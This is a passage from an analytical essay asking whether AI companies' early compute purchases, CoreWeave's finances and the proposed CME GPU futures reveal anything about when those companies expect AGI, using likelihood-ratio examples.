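| $856 billion | To 2030 | $171 billion | Press reports |

On this measure, the latest figure is almost back to Altman's first one. The spending won't be even, and his $1.4 trillion may include costs that suppliers or partners pay at first, so the match could be a coincidence.

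Altman said OpenAI had to commit early because large infrastructure projects take a long time to build. He also thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that too little would be worse. He and Zuckerberg both said their companies might sell compute to others. But OpenAI didn't have a large advertising business like Meta's that could use a surplus, and few buyers would want that surplus if AI demand were disappointing everywhere.

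He was more specific than the others about dates. In the October broadcast he said OpenAI's goal was a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. That isn't AGI as defined here, since an AI could do research well and still be unable to do most other jobs. But a company serious about the goal would want its compute running before then. Contracts that run into the 2030s cover computing long after that date, so the goal can't explain the whole total.

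### CoreWeave and the cost of being early

CoreWeave, the GPU rental company, borrows money to buy chips and power, then rents them out. If hardware prices are about to rise, a rental company has reason to buy early, because it can then charge the higher rents on servers it bought at the lower price. SemiAnalysis found rental companies hurrying to order hardware for this reason in the spring of 2026.

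Companies that already had capacity benefited from the 2026 shortage. CoreWeave said in November that rents for its older chips, including the H100, had risen 30% to 50% in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). The company's adjusted operating margin rose from 1% in the first quarter to 10% in the third. It can't raise rents for customers who are still on long contracts, so it mostly benefits from the increases when old contracts end.

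CoreWeave raised the bottom of its 2026 capex range from $35 billion to $37 billion and left the top at $39 billion. It did so because it expects to install equipment and hand it over to customers sooner than planned, according to dpa-AFX's *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Even the bottom of that range is nearly three times the revenue CoreWeave expects for the year.

CoreWeave has secured far more power than it uses. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts in operation at the end of September and more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract. At Epoch's estimate of very roughly $24 billion of computing equipment per gigawatt, filling the difference would cost about $70 billion. Most of that money is still unspent, so CoreWeave can fill those sites with whatever chips are on sale when it buys. Being able to choose newer chips is valuable. By CoreWeave's account, one customer's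 first production work on its new Vera Rubin systems ran 4.8 times as many tokens as on GB200s.

CoreWeave's customers had committed to about $132.5 billion of future payments, roughly ten years of revenue at the 2026 level. Michael Intrator, its chief executive, expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. He said the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers now but was holding some back, which makes sense if he expects better terms later.

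Lenders were much more worried than customers. Freedom Bunker's *CoreWeave Pops On Beat And Raise* (2026) reports that before the November results, one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 15%, and insuring its debt against default cost over 11% of the insured amount each year. Under the common assumption that lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, that price implies a default risk of around 18% a year, or somewhat less after subtracting the insurer's profit. Gulf News reports that the shares had fallen close to 40% in a month, as investors moved from AI companies into bonds whose yields were reaching new highs.

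CoreWeave's debt was about $47 billion, after it added $11.8 billion in one quarter. It paid $846 million of interest that quarter, four times its operating income of $207 million, and expected to pay about $1.1 billion the next quarter, which is a little over 9% a year on its existing debt. Borrowing at 15% instead of the 10% assumed earlier would add 15 cents an hour to the user cost of an H100. CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out further unsecured borrowing by the parent company at such yields through 2027, and Intrator said prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia should fund most of that year's spending.

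If Nvidia helps CoreWeave pay for Nvidia chips, it takes on some of the risk that nobody will want to rent them. Prepayments shift the rest of that risk towards customers, including AI laboratories whose own revenue is uncertain.

By Freedom Bunker's count, voters sided with the industry on only one of 45 ballot measures on data centres in the week before CoreWeave's results. New sites may therefore get harder to build, which would make existing permits more valuable. Intrator said almost all of CoreWeave's power was already online or permitted.

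| Buyer | What it did | Reason it gave | Date it gave for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly doubled capex in 2026; secured land and power for 2028 but left the chips until later | To be ready if superintelligence comes early, with the core business as a fallback | None of its own; cited others' range of a few years to seven or longer |
| Microsoft | Slowed leases in early 2025, then rented from smaller companies when capacity ran short | To avoid years of depreciation on one chip generation and dependence on one customer | None in the November 2025 interview |
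| OpenAI | Announced about $1.4 trillion of commitments, some of them only preliminary | Long building times; too little compute is the bigger risk | Automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is short of AGI |
| CoreWeave | Spent earlier in 2026 than planned; contracted for more than twice the power it uses | Equipment could reach customers sooner | None in its results |
| Anthropic | Ordered cautiously, then signed many contracts from late 2025 | Late revenue could bankrupt it | About 50% within one to three years of February 2026 |

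## Whether early buying separates short from long timelines

Most of the companies in that table gave no date for AGI, so an outsider who wants to know what they expect has to work from their orders. The question is how likely the same orders would have been if the company had expected AGI much later. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable an observation is under one belief than under another:

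likelihood ratio = P(early buying if timelines are short) ÷ P(early buying if timelines are long)

A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally likely under both beliefs. To update a belief, the outsider writes it as odds and multiplies them by the ratio.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 25% chance that a company has short timelines like S and a 75% chance that it has long ones like L, so the odds of short timelines are 1 to 3. Suppose also that the company would front-load with probability 0.9 if its timelines were short and 0.7 if they were long. Seeing the company front-load then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, which brings them to about 0.43 to 1. The outsider's probability that the company has short timelines rises from 25% to only 30%.

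When several companies front-load their purchases, this is weaker evidence of short timelines than it would be if they had decided independently. Five independent decisions with the same likelihood ratio would raise an outsider's probability that the whole industry has short timelines from 25% to 54%. The actual increase should be smaller, because the companies' decisions are far from independent. They buy from the same few suppliers, face the same shortage and watch one another.

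And the ratio concerns only what a company believes. A company can be sincere about its AGI date, spend accordingly and be wrong.

### Ordinary reasons to buy early

The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 are invented, but the real ones are probably close together, because L has at least five reasons to buy early that have nothing to do with AGI. Each has a consequence that an outsider could check.

First, customers may already be paying enough to justify buying now. By the user-cost rule, an H100 at its 2025 price has to earn about $2.10 to $2.40 an hour, and completed rentals were at $2.74 an hour in October 2026. At those prices, L should buy too. If companies order chips because of current customer demand, new chips should be in use as soon as they are running, and orders should fall when customers' spending slows. The first prediction fits 2026, when SemiAnalysis described GPUs as very hard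 to find for rent. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, so its 2027 orders will test the second prediction.

Buyers may also expect hardware to get more expensive. If a company thinks equivalent computing will cost 10% more in a year, instead of 33% less, the user cost of a $26,000 H100 falls from $1.63 an hour to about $0.16, and almost any use justifies buying now. Orders should then rise before a price increase and drop after it. Nvidia plans to apply new pricing from its next fiscal year, which begins around the start of February 2027. A rush of orders before then and a lull afterwards would suggest that buyers were responding to prices.

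If companies buy early because of long lead times, they would likely order transformers and secure sites years ahead, leave quicker items until later, and stop ordering so early once deliveries speed up. A company trying to have as much computing power as possible by 2028 would rush all its purchases, including the quicker items.

If companies buy compute early to pre-empt rivals, orders should come in waves, with one company's large contract soon followed by others, and companies should pause when their rivals do. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up in 2025, which is consistent with this pattern, but they may have done so just because they needed it.

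Finally, a company can use spare capacity in another business or rent it to a rival. Colossus 1 in Memphis set the record for the largest AI data centre in February 2025, and Epoch AI now lists its owner as SpaceXAI and its user as Anthropic. So a company that built for its own models could let a competitor use a whole data centre. If this possibility encourages early buying, companies with another large business, or with rivals who would rent the surplus, should buy more of their compute early than companies with neither.

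In a simple model, these reasons bring the likelihood ratio much closer to 1. Suppose each of the five independently has a 20% chance of being enough on its own to make a company buy early. The chance that at least one is enough is then 67%. Suppose also that expecting AGI in two years would be enough 70% of the time, and expecting it in ten years only 5% of the time. S then front-loads with probability 0.90 and L with probability 0.69, almost exactly the figures in the first example. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, compared with 14 without the five reasons.

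Without the ordinary reasons to buy early, the probability of front-loading would be 0.70 for a company that expects short timelines and 0.05 for one that expects long timelines. With that ratio of 14, seeing a company front-load could raise an outsider's belief that it expects short timelines from 25% to 82%. With one ordinary reason left, the ratio is about 3 and the belief rises only to 51%. The ordinary reasons tend to come and go together, since a shortage causes several of them at once. Early buying is therefore weak evidence of short timelines in a year like 2026 but could be strong evidence in a glut.

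### Meta's argument works on either timeline

Zuckerberg designed his case for front-loading compute so that he wouldn't have to know when superintelligence will arrive. If it arrives late, Meta's advertising business can use the compute. The plan makes business sense, but outsiders can infer little from it about how soon he expects superintelligence.

Suppose Meta buys $10 billion of chips two years early. If the chips sit idle, Meta wastes about $6.3 billion, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that having the chips ready is worth $20 billion if superintelligence arrives within those two years. Meta should then buy early if it thinks the chance of superintelligence arriving in that time is above 24%. But if using the chips to improve advertising recovers four fifths of the waste, the chance has to be only about 6%.

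Someone who expects AGI in ten years could easily give it a 6% chance of arriving in two. Meta's orders are therefore good evidence that its leaders don't rule out early superintelligence, provided its other needs wouldn't have led to the same orders, but poor evidence that they think it likely. If a company in Meta's position would buy early with probability 0.95 when its leaders expect short timelines and 0.85 when they expect long ones, an outsider who gave a 25% chance that Meta's leaders expect short timelines should raise it to 27% after seeing the orders.

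This also works only if the company has a real fallback. A company with no advertising business and no buyer for its surplus would need the 24%, so the same order from it would be better evidence of short timelines.

### Whether restraint shows long timelines

Dwarkesh Patel made the opposite inference, taking Anthropic's caution as a sign of longer timelines. His argument is strong under the first example's numbers, where a company holds back with probability 0.1 if its timelines are short and 0.3 if they are long. Seeing a company hold back would then lower an outsider's probability of short timelines from 25% to 10%, a bigger change than seeing it front-load would produce.

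But those numbers assume a company that could survive being wrong. In the earlier example, the risk of bankruptcy made both S and L hold back. Suppose a company in Anthropic's position at the start of 2026 would hold back with probability 0.6 if it expected short timelines and 0.8 if it expected long ones. Seeing it hold back would lower the outsider's probability that it expects short timelines from 25% to 20%.

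Anthropic's later orders support this reading. Its growing revenue and cash are enough to explain them, whereas treating them as a forecast would imply that its leaders came to expect AGI far sooner during 2026.

A difference in timelines also doesn't obviously explain why OpenAI's compute plans are about three times as large as Anthropic's. The Decoder reports that Anthropic planned at least 10 gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 in 2025 alone. Yet Amodei's forecast and Altman's goal both fall within a few years. Amodei explained the gap in plans by saying that some competitors do things because they sound cool. He competes with them, so he isn't neutral, but if he is even partly right, some early orders weren't based on any calculation about AGI.

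Not buying more chips would be stronger evidence about a company's timelines if the company had plenty of cash, available supply and profitable uses for them. If such a company said it expected AGI in two years and still didn't buy, the risk of bankruptcy couldn't explain its decision.

### Purchases that would tell S from L

An order discriminates between the two buyers when the ordinary reasons for it are missing and only the date is left. These predictions assume that neither buyer faces bankruptcy:

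| Purchase | S | L | What would spoil the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying extra for early delivery of capacity that has no customer | Pays | Declines | A customer about to sign |
| Buying current chips when a much better generation is 18 months away | Buys | Waits | Chips that earn their user cost meanwhile |
| Continuing to front-load while rents fall | Continues | Stops | Rents that fall only because better chips arrive |
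| Holding sites and power but no chips | Only until the last safe ordering date | For years | Chips that suppliers can deliver at once |

Early delivery is worth much more to S than to L. Cutting the delivery time from 18 months to 12 doubles the time S can use the capacity before AGI, from six months to a year, while L's time increases only from 102 months to 108. Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term rentals in 2026 looks like a purchase made for early delivery, but Anthropic had customers waiting, and L would have served them too.

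Whether buying old chips suggests short timelines depends on how soon the new ones arrive. Suppose the next generation will do twice as much work per dollar, the buyer makes one purchase, and the chips earn nothing before AGI. If AGI is T months away, chips bought today do T months of work by then. New chips bought after t months do the equivalent of 2 × (T − t), so buying today is better only if t is more than half of T. S should therefore buy old chips only if the new ones are over a year away, and L only if they are over five years away. If the new generation goes on sale in three months, even S should wait, and a company that buys the old one is probably short of capacity today.

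For example, many companies were still buying H100s in late 2024, when the GB200 was already on sale. Neither S nor L would have bought H100s to prepare for AGI if they could have gotten GB200s immediately.

Early buying would be the best test of short timelines when rents are falling, because falling rents remove several ordinary reasons to buy early. The closest case so far came in October 2025, when Zuckerberg promised to front-load aggressively and Altman announced $1.4 trillion of commitments while one-year H100 contracts were at their low of $1.70 an hour. Those announcements are somewhat better evidence of short timelines than any purchase made during the 2026 shortage.

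This test is weaker than it looks, though. If an H100 rented for $4.70 in March 2023 and its rent fell only as fast as Epoch AI's 49% yearly progress implies, it would have rented for about $1.68 by October 2025. So the low rent doesn't prove that computing in general was abundant. Microsoft said that month that it was short of capacity, and Zuckerberg had his fallback. A cleaner test would need rents for both new and old chips to fall well below that trend while companies with idle machines kept ordering.

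An empty site is evidence of long timelines only after a buyer with short timelines would have ordered chips for it. S expects AGI in late 2028, so with an 18-month lead time, S can wait until about May 2027 to order chips. In July 2026, Meta had secured land and power for 2028 but had put off choosing the chips, which is consistent with both short and long timelines. If Meta still had few chips on order for 2028 by the summer of 2027, its behaviour would be hard to reconcile with S's timeline, unless deliveries had become much faster.

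### What other writers infer from money

Some researchers put more trust in spending as evidence about timelines. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of AGI forecasts, count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value, because it reflects "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Their argument has some merit, since the buyers see their own unreleased models, customers' usage and research results before anyone else does.

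But a buyer with money at stake has a reason to predict correctly whatever determines its profit. For a data centre opening in 2028, that is mainly the demand for computing from then on, and AGI is only one possible source of that demand. Sarma and colleagues also observe that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Such people decide a company's order together, so the order may not reflect a single predicted date for AGI.

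*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses interest rates and share prices to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues in an appendix that if investors expected AGI that could replace most human labour, interest rates would be high, shares in companies that AGI could replace would be cheap, and shares in companies selling what AGI needs would be expensive. It concludes that investors thought such AGI unlikely by 2043.

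The two arguments concern different groups: RAND's reviewers considered the companies that build AI, while the 2023 paper considered everyone who buys bonds and shares. Both groups could be acting on their beliefs and simply disagree. The market test also has the same weakness as the test based on orders. AGI needs computing, so high chip prices and rents would fit an approaching AGI, but they would equally fit a boom in programming agents that never get much better. Andrews and Farboodi's bond study also showed that long-term interest rates have not moved around AI releases as the argument predicts.

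### Prices for computing that nobody has used yet

An order shows what one company decided, while a price for future computing would combine the views of many buyers and sellers and apply to a specific date.

Such prices can be worked out from existing contracts. Salas, in *Measuring AI Usage Supply-Demand*, distinguishes the spot rate, which is the rent today, from the term rate for a contract of a fixed length and the forward rate for a later period that the term rates imply. Leaving out interest, the forward rate for the second year is:

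second-year rate = 2 × two-year rate − one-year rate

In March 2026, SemiAnalysis put a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 an hour, and Dylan Patel knew of AI laboratories paying up to $2.40 on contracts of two to three years. If the first year is priced at $2.35, a two-year contract at $2.40 implies a rate of $2.45 in the second year. If rents had followed hardware progress alone, the second-year rate would have been about $1.58. The calculation is rough because it compares the top of a range with a survey figure, but it suggests that these renters didn't expect an H100 to get cheaper soon.

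A forward curve plots forward rates for successive months. In April, Silicon Data (2026) launched one for the A100, H100 and B200 that extends 36 months ahead. It found that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than renting on demand and sometimes cost more, which it attributed to buyers wanting guaranteed capacity. If that is right, forward rates include a premium for guaranteed capacity and so overstate the rents that buyers expect.

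Kalshi (2026), an exchange where people trade on the outcome of events, followed in July with curves for the B200, H200 and A100, built from its own markets in weekly and monthly chip prices. Nobody can trade the curves, but companies can use them as reference prices for private deals. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reports that in the spring, traders in the underlying markets gave a 40% chance that a B200 would rent for at least $5.91 an hour that Friday. Such short-term odds don't help predict prices in 2028.

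### The delayed futures market

CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, wants to list contracts that extend much further into the future. A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) describes one contract based on H100 rental prices and one based on B200 rental prices, both using Silicon Data's indexes. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month, and CME would list a contract for each of 36 consecutive months. The contracts settle in cash, not in computing time.

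Suppose a company will need 1,000 H100s for one month next year and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.50 an hour. If the index is at $3.50 when they expire, the company receives $730,000, which offsets the increase in its rent. If the index is at $1.50, the company pays $730,000 but saves about that much on rent. Either way, it ends up paying about $2.50 an hour.

A company with a long lease could instead sell futures to protect itself in case computing gets much cheaper. Its lease would then be even weaker evidence of what it expects, because it would have passed part of the risk to someone else.

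The contracts pay out in money, so they wouldn't give a buyer with short timelines the chips it needs in a severe shortage. They would be more useful to a buyer with long timelines, which could put off buying hardware and still limit what it pays to rent in the meantime.

CME planned to start trading the contracts on 5 October 2026, but the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) didn't finish its review in time. On 21 September the CFTC told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and that it would take 45 more days, until 9 November, according to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026). It then extended the review by at least another 60 days, 聯合新聞網 reported, citing the Financial Times. The review now runs to 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026).

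That last source is a press release from a company with a commercial interest in a competing market. It announces that professional traders can already buy compute futures on a venue regulated in Cyprus under EU rules, with prices from another index provider, Compute Desk. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive had complained in August about the length of the American review when Kalshi already offered a similar product.

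The regulator's worries also matter to anyone interpreting the prices. US law requires a futures contract to settle against a reliable, public price from a market with enough trading. The CFTC's request for comments describes compute pricing as fragmented and opaque, with most deals private and unreported (summarised in Mondaq, 2026). The CFTC asked whether it should allow a contract to settle on a price it can't independently check, and how to stop a large provider from manipulating an index. It had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

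Earlier attempts to trade computing as a commodity failed partly because buyers and sellers couldn't agree on a standard unit. Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, which opened in 2014 to trade spare cloud capacity, closed in 2016, according to Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset*. Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* (2026) reports that traders of internet bandwidth had the same problem in 1999, and that their market collapsed with its backer, Enron. An hour on a named Nvidia chip is easier to define, but the chip goes out of date, so CME needs separate contracts for the H100 and the B200.

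### What a rising or falling curve would mean

Salas reads a rising curve as a sign that traders expect demand to grow or supply to stay tight, and a falling curve as a sign that they expect new capacity to arrive or demand to weaken. A curve that rises and then falls suggests a shortage that traders expect to end. He also recommends comparing the curve with investment. If companies keep announcing data centres while forward rents drop, supply may be catching up.

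However, an H100 price curve has to be adjusted for hardware progress before it can show whether traders expect computing to become scarcer. Al Bayan gives Silicon Data's H100 rent as $2.77 an hour in October 2026. If computing as a whole stayed as scarce as it was then, and hardware kept improving by 49% a year, an H100 should rent for about $1.86 after one year and $0.84 after three. A flat curve would therefore mean that traders expected computing to become much scarcer, and a gently falling one could mean the same.

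Oil traders can keep the price of future oil in line with today's by buying oil, storing it and selling it later. 杨 explains in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that this doesn't work for computing, because an unused GPU hour is lost. Forward rents can therefore move far from current ones, which makes them more sensitive to what traders expect. But they also depend on who most wants protection against rent changes. If it is rental companies and their lenders, they will accept less than the rent they expect, and forward rents will be too low as a forecast. If it is AI laboratories, forward rents will be too high.

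None of this requires a view on AGI. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) prices futures on AI usage with a model in which the price keeps returning to a long-run average. Improving technology lowers that average over time, and sudden changes in demand or supply make the price jump. The model can produce rising and falling futures curves without assuming an AGI date.

The curve measures expected scarcity, and AGI can come with or without scarcity. A market full of people like L would produce a rising curve if they expected memory to stay scarce until 2028, while a market full of people like S could produce a falling one if they expected new factories and better algorithms to outpace AGI's demand for chips.

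Comparing contract prices for mid-2028 and early 2029 might still help. RenewEconomy's *Spitting chips*, an analyst's review of the industry's finances, predicts that supply growth will catch up with demand growth around 2028, after which rents for older chips will fall towards their running costs. S expects AGI in the same year. If traders came to agree with S, and thought AGI would make every working chip valuable, H100 contracts for early 2029 should be priced above those for mid-2028, whereas the analyst expects prices to be falling then. If traders expected AGI but also an electricity shortage, H100s would lose value and only B200 contracts would be priced higher for early 2029. A popular new programming agent could also raise early-2029 prices.

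A few companies can also move this market. Nvidia supplies most of the chips, a handful of cloud companies hold most of the capacity, and a few AI laboratories account for much of the demand. If Anthropic or OpenAI reserved a large block of compute for 2028, forward rental prices for that year would probably rise. An outsider who treated the order and the higher price as separate evidence of short timelines would be counting the same decision twice.

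Even a busy, honest market would cover only 36 months. If CME lists its first contracts in January 2027, the last will be for December 2029. That period includes the date S expects, but L's date is seven years later, so a trader who agrees with L and one who thinks AGI will never arrive would have no reason to pay different prices.
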